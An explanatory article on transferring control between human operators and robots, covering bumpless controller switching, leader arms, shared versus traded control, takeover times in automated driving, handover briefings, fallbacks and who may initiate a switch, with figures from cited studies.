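Here $u$ is the command to the motor, and $e$ is the error, the gap between the target and the measured position. The first term depends on the present error and the second on the sum of all past errors. The second term lets an arm hold a weight at the right height, because once the error is zero, the first term is zero too and the sum supplies the force.

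Suppose the motors need 6 newtons to hold up an arm carrying a cup. An operator keeps the arm 2 centimetres below the software's target for 10 seconds, then lets the software take over. With $k_p$ at 1 newton per centimetre, the present error contributes 2 newtons. With $k_i$ at 0.5, the total force also depends on how the software handled the stored term while the operator had control.

| Stored term at the switch | Force at the switch | Effect |
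|---|---|---|
| It kept growing, to 0.5 × 2 × 10 = 10 N | 12 N | The arm jerks upwards |
| The software reset it to 0 | 2 N | The arm drops |
| The software set it to 6 − 2 = 4 N | 6 N | No jump |

In the last case, the stored term grows at first by 1 newton per second, so the arm begins to rise gently towards the target.

MathWorks, which makes engineering software, describes a controller that sets its stored term automatically. While a human has control, the controller runs in a tracking mode and keeps adjusting the term so that its output matches the command in use. *Adaptive Control* (2024) takes a similar approach for controllers with a longer memory, filling it with recent measurements and manual commands. Other controllers calculate only the change in the command and add it to the previous command. According to *Implementation*, a textbook chapter on these controllers, this makes it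 easy to switch without a jump in the command.

The rules in ordinary factories are simpler. ISA Interchange, an automation engineers' site, reports that in most plants, switching to manual leaves the output unchanged, and switching to automatic sets the target to the current measured value. A robot arm switched to automatic this way would hold still until it received a new target.

Many of these methods are easiest to apply when nothing is moving, but control often passes while the robot is in motion. The new controller then has to match the robot's speed as well as its position. If it matched only the position of an arm carrying a full cup, it could stop the arm abruptly and spill the contents.

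### Copying the change instead of the pose

The same idea of adding changes to the present state works for a robot's fingers. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, built a system called HandITL for operators with sensor gloves. When the operator presses a foot pedal at time $t_0$, the software notes the pose of both the human hand and the robot hand. From then on, it tries to make the change in the robot's hand equal to the change in the operator's:

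$$v_i^{\text{robot}}(t) - v_i^{\text{robot}}(t_0) \approx v_i^{\text{human}}(t) - v_i^{\text{human}}(t_0)$$

where $v_i$ is the vector from the wrist to fingertip $i$, with the human's vectors scaled to the robot's hand. At the moment of the switch both sides are zero, so the robot keeps its grip even if the operator's hand is open. The software takes a new starting pose at every takeover, which engineers call re-anchoring.

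This method leaves the original difference in place. If the operator's finger starts 3 centimetres further open than the robot's and closes by 1 centimetre, the robot's finger also closes by 1 centimetre, so the operator's finger is still 3 centimetres further open. This makes pinching difficult. HandITL therefore gives more weight to the gap between thumb and fingertip as the operator's fingers come together. It also penalizes collisions between the robot's fingers and abrupt changes in its joints.

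For the arms, HandITL adds the operator's wrist movement to the policy's target:

$$p_{\text{target}} = p_{\text{policy}} + g\, v_{\text{wrist}}\, \Delta t$$

Here $v_{\text{wrist}}$ is the wrist's speed and direction, measured over 0.04 seconds and smoothed; $g$ sets how strongly the arm responds; and $\Delta t$ is one time step. When the wrist stops, the added movement fades to zero, so the operator doesn't have to bring the hand back to a neutral position. The operator can choose between full takeover, where human input dominates, and a "copilot" mode, where the policy produces most of the motion and the human adds small corrections.

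Li and colleagues tested finger takeovers with two operators and a robot that held either a drill or a bread clip. Each trial included three takeovers, for a total of 30 per task and method. When the robot's hand switched directly to the operator's pose, it often dropped the tool or let go of the drill's trigger. With HandITL, the hand kept a stable grip in nearly every case. The average jump in the finger commands fell by 99.8% for the bread clip and by about 99% for the drill, where the jumps were smaller to begin with.

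A smooth switch is of little use if the operator can't work well afterwards. In a further test, the operators were already in control at the start, so the results exclude the jump at the switch.

| Ten trials per task | Copying the pose | HandITL |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing parts, average time | 52.9 s | 42.8 s |
| – first operator | 43.9 s | 40.0 s |
| – second operator | 61.9 s | 45.6 s |
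| – repeated grasps | 8 | 1 |
| Picking up the drill, average time | 15.5 s | 14.4 s |
| – operator managed to press the trigger | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Most of the time saved came from one of the two operators, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The trigger result shows a drawback of copying changes in pose, which is that the robot's fingers were not quite where the operator's were, and without a sense of touch the operators needed a moment to adapt. Copying changes is also not enough by itself. Two simpler methods that copied changes without HandITL's extra terms were slower than copying the pose itself, taking 56.7 and 68.0 seconds for the parts, because errors accumulated and the fingers pinched badly.

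### Moving the operator's arms with the robot's

Another solution is to prevent the difference in pose. The operator controls the robot with a *leader arm*, a small motorized arm whose movements the robot copies. While the policy is in control, the motors make the leader arm copy the robot instead, so it already matches the robot's pose when the operator takes hold of it. AutoIntervene, the system by Tang and Zhi, also aligns the operator's leader arms this way.

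*RoboCopilot* (2025) gives an equation for the torque in the leader arm's motors:

$$\tau_L = c_1 K_p(\theta_F - \theta_L) + c_2 K_d(\dot\theta_F - \dot\theta_L)$$

$\theta_L$ and $\theta_F$ are the joint angles of the leader arm and the robot. The further apart they are, the harder the motors pull the leader arm towards the robot's pose. The second term does the same for their speeds, which helps if the robot is moving when control switches. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ scale the forces down so the operator can feel what the robot touches without feeling its full weight.

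The two arms need not have the same shape. In the system that Yan and colleagues built, the software converts the position of the robot's gripper into a position for the leader arm's handle, and back again:

$$x_{\text{robot}} = s\,(x_{\text{leader}} - c_{\text{leader}}) + c_{\text{task}}$$

where $c_{\text{leader}}$ and $c_{\text{task}}$ are the centres of the two workspaces. The scale $s$ is 2 for moving objects over a distance and 0.5 for precise work such as insertion. The policy and the operator both produce commands all the time, but the software sends only one of the two streams to the robot.

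The scale $s$ has to stay fixed while control goes back and forth. With $s$ at 2, a handle 10 centimetres from its centre puts the gripper 20 centimetres from the centre of the task. If $s$ changed to 0.5 while the handle stayed in place, the gripper would jump 15 centimetres, to 5 centimetres from the centre. To change the scale safely, the software would first have to move the handle or choose new centres.

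*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) uses leader arms to control a robot with two arms, a torso and a wheeled base. The leader arms follow the policy's targets, and the operator takes over by touching a grip with copper electrodes in it. A touch transfers control of the whole robot at once, because otherwise the policy might drive the base away while the operator was steering the arms. When the operator lets go, control returns to the policy, which plans again from the corrected position. Fingers can lose contact for a moment during a difficult movement, so the software waits briefly before it treats a release as real, and it uses different thresholds for touch and release.

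The robot can also adapt its plan to the operator's last pose. In *Human Preferences and Robot Constraints Aware Shared Control* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a robot chose how to grasp an object based partly on the current pose of the operator's hand, which made its movements smoother when control passed from human to robot. If the operator has already turned the gripper sideways to fit a cup's handle, a grasp from the side requires less movement than one from above.

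### Old commands and a standby state

When a human takes over, a policy that produces movements in batches may still have half a second of movement waiting, which the software has to delete. The robot then has no controller until the human is ready. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles this interval with a sequence of states. In its system, two people supervise twelve robots. A floor operator walks among the robots, watches for trouble and puts objects back in place. A teleoperator sits at a console with a virtual-reality headset and steers whichever robot needs help.

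| State | What starts it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new batch of movements arrives from the policy | The robot carries them out |
| Takeover standby | The floor operator presses a key, or a trained model predicts that the robot needs help | The software deletes the old movements, and the robot waits |
| Human control | The robot is in standby and the teleoperator's commands are arriving | The teleoperator steers |
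| Reset | The floor operator or a model that detects the end of the task calls for it | The software stops and locks the robot so that a person can rearrange the scene |

When control passes from the policy to a human teleoperator, the software checks that the teleoperator's commands are arriving before letting those commands move the arm. A key press alone isn't enough, because the teleoperator may still be steering another robot or the connection may not be ready. The software also keeps the arm's control loop separate from the network traffic, so a slow connection doesn't delay the arm's other work.

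HELP's robots reached success rates of 80% to 95% on four tasks, but that was after several rounds of training, so the figures don't show how much the standby state contributed. Standby also works only when the robot can wait safely. A robot holding a test tube can wait for the teleoperator, but one that has tilted a jug will keep pouring, so it has to reach a safe point first, as in CIRRA's plans.

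### Switching or sharing at a drawer

All of these methods make a switch smoother, while shared control removes the need to switch. *Evaluating trading and sharing control for constraint motion tasks* (Hofland, 2018), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, directly compares traded and shared control.

Twelve people used a motorized handle to make a simulated robot arm open a drawer, either entirely by hand, with traded control, or with haptic shared control, in which the software pushes on the handle to guide the person's hand. It pushed with 1 newton for every centimetre that the hand strayed from the software's planned path, up to 10 newtons. In traded control, the robot followed the same path by itself, and the person could press the space bar to take over. Participants made 24 attempts with each form of assistance. The software's model of the drawer's position was correct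 in half of these attempts and off by 4 centimetres in the rest, which was enough to make the robot miss the drawer's handle or jam.

| Averages | By hand | Shared, accurate model | Traded, accurate model | Shared, model off by 4 cm | Traded, model off by 4 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to open the drawer | 6.7 s | 4.8 s | 4.8 s | 6.2 s | 9.3 s |
| Peak collision force on approach | 61 N | 65 N | 20 N | 64 N | 63 N |
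| Time touching the tabletop | 0.29 s | 0.18 s | 0.01 s | 0.35 s | 1.39 s |

With an accurate model, shared and traded control took the same time, but traded control was much gentler because the robot did everything in 97% of those attempts. With an inaccurate model, traded control was three seconds slower than shared control. Across all attempts, the differences in time were not statistically significant.

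The robot's contact with the tabletop helps explain the slower times. Hofland thinks this contact was most likely unintentional, although people steering by hand also used the tabletop as a guide. In traded control, the gripper pressed against the tabletop for more than a second, apparently because people were slow to notice that it had jammed. In shared control, they kept a hand on the handle throughout and corrected the path earlier.

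If these averages held at any error rate, traded control would save time only with a model that was right in more than 99% of attempts. Hofland had limited the robot's speed so that people could follow what it was doing, and a faster robot would do better. However, people expected an error every other time and watched closely. Hofland thinks that if errors were rarer, they would pay less attention and react more slowly.

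The experiment did not measure the jolt at a switch. When someone pressed the space bar, the simulation froze and showed a countdown, and Hofland removed that time from the results. The extra three seconds were therefore spent noticing and repairing the robot's error, and a real switch would add to them. In the experiment, control also passed only from robot to human.

### Changing the shares gradually

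The robot's share of control doesn't have to be fixed. In addition to takeover and equal blending, Zhou and colleagues tested a version of SAPS in which the share depends on how well the two commands agree:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the human's command and the policy's. If both point the same way, the robot's share $\alpha$ is 99.8%. If they are at right angles, it is 50%, and if they are opposite, it is 0.2%. A person who wants to stop the robot from reaching for the wrong cup can pull straight back and get almost complete control.

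In the simulated tasks, with 14 participants, this version did best, succeeding in 75.0% of attempts compared with 65.5% for takeover and 8.3% for the VLA alone. On the real arm, takeover did best, and this version succeeded in 67.2% of attempts. In both settings, the best method let the human overrule the robot completely.

If a system returns control to the policy as soon as the person stops steering, it needs some way to keep the policy from undoing the person's work. Otherwise, the policy might drop a cup that the person had just picked up. On the real arm, the policy could not change the gripper for five seconds after the person had opened or closed it.

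Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, instead make the robot's share depend on how sure it is of the operator's goal. Their software tracks the operator's gaze and joystick movements and gives each object $i$ a probability $b_i$ of being the target. It then calculates the *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

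$$\hat H = -\frac{\sum_i b_i \log b_i}{\log n}$$

where $n$ is the number of objects. At each step the controller looks for a path that keeps two costs low. The distance from the operator's commanded position has weight $\hat H$, and the distance from the likely targets has weight $1-\hat H$. With six equally likely objects, $\hat H$ is 1 and the human has full control of the position. With one object at 90% and the other five at 2% each, $\hat H$ is 0.27, so the robot's side has 73% of the weight.

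In a test of this controller, twenty people used a gamepad to pick objects out of a box in a set order. They took 4.4 seconds per object, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two earlier controllers. The new controller reached 90% confidence in the target after 2.6 seconds on average, so it could start helping early.

The result doesn't show that a gradual change is better than a clean switch, because neither of the earlier controllers was plain traded control. The faster of the two comes closest to a clean switch. The operator steers until the gripper is near a target known in advance, and the robot then makes the final approach. People rated both this controller and the new one 6.35 out of 7 for predictability. The earlier controller may have been slower more because it starts helping late than because it starts suddenly.

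The formula also has a weakness, because it can give the robot's side most of the weight before the software has identified which object the operator wants. Suppose the software has ruled out four of the six objects and assigns equal probability to the other two. $\hat H$ is then 0.39, which gives the robot's side 61% of the weight. The robot's side pulls towards both objects, so the gripper tends towards the space between them until the operator's gaze or steering shows which one they want.

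### Who made the movement?

Blending suits cases where human and robot differ only over a detail. In the Delft experiment, the model was wrong in only one direction, so the guidance was still correct in the others. HandITL's copilot mode is for such small corrections. An hour of copilot recordings generally improved the policy more than an hour of full takeovers. Li and colleagues think this is because the copilot recordings stayed closer to the policy's own movements.

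Averaging the human's and the policy's commands works badly when their plans are both good but different. Zhou and colleagues describe a policy that goes left around an obstacle while the user tries to go right. If both commands also point forward, their average can send the arm straight into the obstacle, though either the user or the policy alone would have avoided it.

This makes it hard to say who is responsible for a blended movement. In traded control, a record of the switches identifies who was steering when a cup fell, though it may not explain why. For every time step, Ai and colleagues record who had control, the command the robot carried out and the command the policy proposed. A record of a blended movement would need both commands and their shares to show how much each contributed, and it still wouldn't establish who should have prevented the accident.

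The operator may not realize how much of the movement is the robot's. In the study by Genua and colleagues, the robot's share averaged 68%, yet people rated the statement "I felt I was in control of the robot" 5.65 out of 7. That feeling is welcome while the robot is right, but it can be a problem if the robot heads for the wrong object, because the operator has received no signal that it is their turn to act.

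## What does the human need when control comes back?

An operator whose controls exactly match the robot's pose can still take over badly if they don't know what the robot was doing. Suppose a robot arm has been unloading a dishwasher for 40 minutes when it stops with a glass in its gripper and signals for help. An operator who has only been watching has to work out where the glass was going, why the arm stopped and what it might hit, which someone who had been steering would already know.

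### Why watching is poor preparation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. The operator gets less practice as the automation improves.

Physical skills fade without use, especially the judgement of when and how strongly to act. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one, and may be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own misjudged action. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill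 than normal running.

Operators who only watch also lose track of the current situation. People who control a process keep in mind the latest readings, as well as predictions and decisions that will matter later. Bainbridge called this *working storage* and noted that it takes time to build up. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

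Telling people to watch more carefully doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They also monitor less well once the automation has worked acceptably for a long time and they have come to trust it, even though it can still fail.

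Good automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a gripper keeps tightening as a wet glass slips, the operator sees a steady glass until the motor reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor for such unusual changes, and to fail obviously rather than gradually.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People did a navigation task with an expert system, software that makes or recommends decisions using stored knowledge. The researchers varied how much control people kept, and then the system failed. Lower situation awareness went together with slower decisions after the failure, and how much control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. The researchers thought people most likely lost awareness because they had stopped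 working things out for themselves and were only taking in information.

*A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025) proposes that a person needs very little awareness of the situation when the surroundings are easy or the robot is capable, and much more when the surroundings are difficult or the robot can do little alone. It is therefore sensible for the operator to look away while the robot works well. But a robot usually asks for help because it has reached the limit of its abilities, so the operator suddenly needs much more awareness when control comes back.

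### How long does a human takeover take?

Researchers have measured this most in driving, because some automated cars let drivers read or watch a film and then signal them to take the wheel. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The time from a request or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it partly reflects how long people chose to take.

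Average takeover times also hide slow drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some participants could have taken much longer than the mean, and that the analysis covered takeover time but not how well people drove. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, which Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* summarizes, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent.

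Touching the controls is only an early step in taking over. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath studied the later steps with 60 people in a simulator. Some were reading or playing Tetris on a tablet when the car asked them to take over.

| Step | Time by which 90% of highly distracted drivers had done it |
|---|---|
| Look at the road | 3–4 s |
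| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Switch off the automation | 7–8 s |
| Look at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

Many drivers switched off the automation several seconds before they checked the traffic behind them or their own speed. The simulated car drove at 120 km/h, so it covered 400 to 500 metres in 12 to 15 seconds. Even drivers whose only task was to monitor the car reacted more slowly than people who had been driving all along.

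A driver who glances at a mirror is gathering information but may not yet have good control of the car. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* measured control more directly and found that steering and speed took about eight to ten seconds to settle after the takeover. The drivers' skin conductance, a sign of stress or arousal, was still changing after that. If a driver takes 2.7 seconds to respond and another eight to ten to settle, stable driving returns more than ten seconds after the request.

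British rules for one automated lane-keeping system give the driver ten seconds to take over. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) tested takeovers with 97 people in two simulators. They watched films, played Tetris, read magazines, did puzzles, drank water or pretended to eat popcorn while the car drove itself for two to four minutes. Nobody told them about the ten-second limit, and some exceeded it. Small actions, such as putting the lid back on a pen, could delay a driver.

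The quickest takeovers in that study were not always the best. People using a phone often took the wheel quickly because they kept using the phone as they started to drive. Drivers also rarely checked their mirrors and mostly looked at the road and the speedometer. A car that measured only the time until someone touched the wheel would count some of these distracted takeovers as successes.

### How much time should people get?

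Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on this question. They separate the time a driver needs for a first deliberate action from the margin after it:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

Researchers recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds in their examples. In the ten examples with usable figures, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer after the driver's first action averaged 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. A fixed budget based on these averages would be too short for the minority of people who take much longer than the rest.

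Giving every driver a minute's notice would not solve this either, because drivers may ignore a very early request as a false alarm, and beyond a certain point extra time does little for safety. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car instead predict how long the driver will need in the current situation and add a suitable buffer. Researchers still know little about how large that buffer should be for different people.

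### Which findings carry over to robots?

Takeover times measured in driving transfer poorly to robots. A driver sits in the vehicle, sees the road directly and has usually driven for years. A remote operator may see the scene through one camera, use an unfamiliar controller and have to find out what went wrong before acting. But many robot arms can stop and wait, which a car on a motorway can't do safely. Even within driving, some effects remain unsettled. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to take over when there was other traffic, whereas *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links higher traffic volumes with shorter times.

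The differences between conditions are more useful to a robot designer than the averages. The table lists some of the differences that Zhang and colleagues report, with possible implications for robots. The figure for alerts comes from only a few studies.

| Condition | Effect on average takeover time | What it suggests for robots |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 s longer | Expect a delay if the operator has to put something down |
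| Alert by sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 s shorter | Don't rely on a light or a message on a screen |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter | Let operators practise takeovers before they need them |
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s longer | Don't treat a slow response as proof that the operator is incapable |

The advice about lights fits the robot study by Fong and colleagues, in which some users never noticed the small blinking light that meant the robot had a question. The distinction between touching the controls and regaining good control should also apply to robots, since an operator can grab the joystick within a second without knowing that the gripper is holding a glass.

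Practice can slow the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical. For the dishwasher robot, the operator could unload a few glasses by hand each day. Unloading glasses won't prepare the operator for an unusual failure, so training should also include rare faults and general ways to diagnose problems. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators learn the least from their daily work.

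### Replaying the last few seconds

Robots can also help the operator catch up by showing what just happened. Sellner, Heger and colleagues tested this in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* with three robots that built a square frame from beams and connectors. One robot held a connector still, another inserted the beam and a third carried cameras. A remote human could take over part of the job and later give it back, which the researchers call *sliding autonomy*. Since that person might be busy with another team of robots, the software recorded the last few seconds and could replay them when a robot requested help.

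In the experiment, 32 people tried to identify why a robot had failed to insert a beam. They first saw one example of each of seven types of error. Between trials they played a video game, so they were not following the robots when a request arrived. The replay was a still picture or a clip of 5, 10 or 20 seconds. Some people saw one video from the camera robot, and others also saw a drawing of the beam and connector, two more videos, or both. Each person worked with four of the 16 combinations of replay length and views.

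| | Fastest diagnosis | Most accurate diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of replay | 5–10 s | 20 s, but not significantly better than 10 s |
| Display | One video, with or without the drawing | Three videos; adding the drawing made no significant difference |

The clock started at the beginning of the clip, and people had to watch the whole clip before answering. They still answered sooner with a clip of 5 or 10 seconds than with a still picture. With 20 seconds, the extra viewing time outweighed the benefit. A shorter report on this work, *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy* (2006), says people were most accurate with 10 seconds of three videos, which fits the small difference between 10 and 20 seconds.

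The best choice depends on how serious a mistake would be. Sellner and colleagues measured only the diagnosis, not the repair. If an operator decides in five seconds that the beam is too high when it is stuck, the wrong repair could waste far more time than a longer clip would have taken. The participants were also new to the robots, and experts might need less footage to reach the same accuracy.

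### What should a handover briefing contain?

A replay shows what happened, but the operator still has to interpret it. In the augmented-reality study by Qu and colleagues, people who could see the robot's path were no better at saying what the robot was doing. The Department for Transport likewise suggests that a car's display should explain the request more clearly, because drivers seemed unsure where to look for the information.

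The operator's first movements depend on four facts: why control is changing, what the robot is holding, what it could hit and how much time is left. To finish the job, they also need the goal and the steps already done. For the robot with the glass, a full briefing could look like this:

| Item | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the switch | "Grip is slipping" | The operator repeats the action that just failed |
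| Object held | "Full glass in gripper" | The operator tilts or drops it |
| Present hazards | "Person behind the arm" | The operator steers into someone outside the camera's view |
| Time left | "14 seconds until the arm lowers the glass" | The operator rushes, or responds too late |
| Goal | "Glass to top shelf" | The operator puts it somewhere else |
| Steps done | "Six of eight glasses put away" | The operator repeats or misses a step |

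The order of the items matters when time is short. At four words a second, a 20-word message takes five seconds to read, which is more than half of the 8.65 seconds in the driving example. If the human must take over quickly, the robot could speak the first few items and leave the goal and the completed steps on the screen. If the robot can wait safely, it can give the whole briefing and the replay. None of the experiments described here tested all six items together, so how much time such a briefing would save is unknown.

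A briefing can also be wrong, because it comes from the software that just failed. If the robot's sensors didn't detect that the glass fell, the briefing will still mention a full glass. The operator can check the briefing against the replay. The robot should also report when it can't identify the cause of a failure, since a confident but wrong explanation could lead the operator to the wrong repair.

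When the operator overrides the robot, there is no time for a briefing, so the operator depends on what the routine display was already showing. The robot can still announce what it is holding and any nearby hazard as soon as the operator touches the joystick.

### Earlier warning and a gradual return

*Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) is an early proposal for giving people more notice of a handover. In its design for an automated car, a planner simulates where the car's decisions could lead. If the planner finds a situation that the car can't handle reliably, it first looks for another plan that might avoid the handover. If there isn't one, the car can warn the driver before the danger is close.

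A second part of the software uses formal rules about the road to recognise dangerous combinations of facts, such as a truck with an unsecured load ahead. The same rules supply the reason for the handover, and a language generator turns that reason into a short message. The car may then interact further with the driver, or take over itself if the driver doesn't respond.

Wiehr and colleagues planned a simulator study with four kinds of handover: a beep alone, a beep with an earlier request, a beep followed by an explanation, and a beep with both. The paper reports no results, so it makes a case for testing early explanations but doesn't show that they work. Prediction also has limits, since a planner can foresee a construction zone or a shelf that the arm can't reach but may not foresee a wet glass starting to slip.

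When there is enough time, the robot could return control in stages:

1. The robot warns the operator, moves to a position where it can wait safely, and keeps control.
2. It gives the briefing and replay. The operator takes hold of the controls and confirms that they are ready.
3. The operator steers at reduced speed for a few seconds to see how the robot responds.
4. The software removes the speed limit.

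The third stage addresses Bainbridge's point about operators who can't tell a fault from their own misjudgement. If the first movements are small and slow, the operator can find out which it is with little risk. Drivers need eight to ten seconds to settle, which suggests that such a stage could help, but only tests on the particular robot arm could show how long the stage should last. Any override must bypass these stages, because an operator who sees the arm moving towards someone's face has no time to confirm anything.

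A confirmation alone is also weak evidence that the operator is ready. At one of the two British sites, participants had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control, but a person can say that while still watching a film. A robot could test the operator's understanding by asking them to choose the reason for the handover from a short list, much as participants did in the beam experiment. This takes extra time, so it suits a robot that can wait.

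### When nobody takes over

The operator may be helping another robot, out of the room or asleep. A robot that gives up control when its request expires would then have no controller. In the simulator used by Kuehn and colleagues, the automation stayed on until the driver switched it off, and the car braked hard by itself if it came too close to the vehicle ahead. A robot should likewise keep lower-level control until a human has taken it.

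The right fallback depends on how quickly the situation can become dangerous. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Other processes, such as flying an aircraft, have to be kept stable. A human can do this if the process can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Where a failure develops within seconds, only a reliable automatic response is fast enough. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system.

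For a robot arm, holding still is often a good first choice because it is easy to carry out and gives people time. It can also cause harm:

| Situation | Danger of holding still | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper is losing hold of a glass | The glass falls | Lower it onto the nearest clear surface |
| The arm is pressing someone's hand against a table | The pressure continues | Reduce the force, then back away slowly |
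| The arm is holding a pan over a lit hob | The food burns or catches fire | Move the pan off the heat and switch off the hob |
| A mobile robot has stopped in a doorway | It blocks the way out | Move to a clear place nearby |
| A car has stopped in a motorway lane | Another vehicle hits it | Slow down with warning lights and leave the lane if possible |

An arm can reasonably retreat along the path it came by, since that space was clear a moment earlier. But a person may have stepped into it, so the arm should move slowly and stop on contact. A fallback should also not rely on whatever has failed. If the camera has failed, a retreat that depends on it is no safer than the original task.

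The robot has to start its fallback early enough to finish it. The longest it can wait for a human is

$$T_{\text{wait}} = T_{\text{danger}} - T_{\text{fallback}}$$

If the grip will fail in 20 seconds and lowering the glass takes 6, the operator has 14 seconds to respond. The briefing should show this figure, because the robot will act after 14 seconds. If the grip will fail in 8 seconds, the operator has only 2, which is less than the average driver needs for a first response. In that case, the robot should lower the glass at once and ask for help afterwards.

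Waiting can also waste time that the robot could use. O'Keeffe, Ward and Villing tested this with robot soccer in *Improving Task Performance through High Level Shared Control of Multiple Robots*. Eight people each played two ten-minute games, commanding a team of three robots against a team that played by itself. In one game, a robot without a command stood idle. In the other, it played on its own until it received a command, and the software cancelled commands that had become outdated, for instance because the ball had moved.

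| | Idle without a command | Playing on without a command |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possession | 35% | 53.5% |
| Games won, drawn and lost | 2, 0, 6 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Commands per minute | 6.1 | 4.8 |

People also reported less frustration when the robots kept playing, even though the software could cancel their commands. But the robots in this test already knew how to play. A robot that has asked for help because it can't grasp a glass shouldn't just keep trying, but it could put down what it is holding and do another part of the job.

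The operator may also return while the fallback is under way. If the arm is halfway through lowering a full glass, it should normally finish before handing over, because switching control midway could spill the glass. The screen should show that the robot still has control and how much longer the movement will take, so the operator can decide whether to wait or override the robot.

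## Who should decide when control changes hands?

Designers can let the operator decide when control changes hands, let the robot decide, or require both to agree. Only the first option lets an operator who comes back while the robot is lowering a full glass choose whether to take over at once or let it finish.

Under *human initiative*, only the human can switch control. The human knows what the work is for and never loses the controls unexpectedly. Many people also want to feel in charge. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a paper on household robots, cites a grasping experiment in which more autonomy improved the robot's performance but weakened the user's sense of agency. But the operator has to notice when a switch would help. *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams* (Jiang and Odom, 2018) cites Baker and Yanco's finding that operators rarely change modes,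 even when a change would improve performance.

In a second arrangement, the robot can ask for a switch, but the human decides. This suits problems that the robot detects first, such as noise in one of its sensors. It works badly when the operator is too busy to answer, like the people who let questions expire in the study by Fong and colleagues.

Under mixed initiative, either the human or the robot can change who has control. This is most useful when the operator can't respond because they are absorbed in another task, injured or cut off from the robot. Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, reserve the term for systems in which each side may seize control from the other. The 1997 trials by Kortenkamp and colleagues did not meet that definition because the human started every change.

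These arrangements give out three separate rights: to propose a switch, to make it and to veto it.

| Arrangement | May propose a switch | May make it | May veto it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human initiative | Human | Human | Nobody |
| The robot may ask | Both | Human | Human |
| Mixed initiative in its simplest form | Both | Both | Nobody, though either can switch back afterwards |

Switching control back is a poor substitute for a veto because it means two switches in quick succession, while a veto leaves the robot doing what it was doing.

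### Software that can take the controls

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested these arrangements on a wheeled robot. The operator could drive it with a joypad or click a point on a map and let it drive itself there. A program called EMICS (Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher) could also switch between the two modes, in either direction.

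EMICS ran a route planner in the background to detect falling performance. The planner used a map without any unexpected obstacles to calculate how fast the robot should be moving towards its destination. EMICS compared this with the robot's actual speed and smoothed the difference over time. If the robot fell too far behind, EMICS treated this as poor performance by whichever of the two, human or robot, had control, and switched to the other without checking whether it would do any better.

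The researchers replayed recordings of earlier runs and chose the settings that best matched the moments when people had switched. The first version used a single cut-off and switched far too often. The second used graded rules and made an exception for a robot that was reversing, since the driver was probably backing out of a tight spot.

In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena of 11 by 13.5 metres and back. Twice in each run, noise in the robot's laser scanner made its self-driving unreliable. The driver also had to work through ten cards twice in each run, each card showing two three-dimensional shapes, and say whether the shapes were the same object rotated or mirror images. The researchers told the drivers to give the cards priority over driving.

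Each person did one run with mixed initiative and one with *robot initiative*, in which only EMICS could switch. The researchers compared these with human-initiative runs that the same people had done seven months earlier.

| Simulated robot, averages | Human initiative | Mixed initiative | Robot initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
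| Time for one set of cards | 40.0 s | 34.5 s | 33.2 s |
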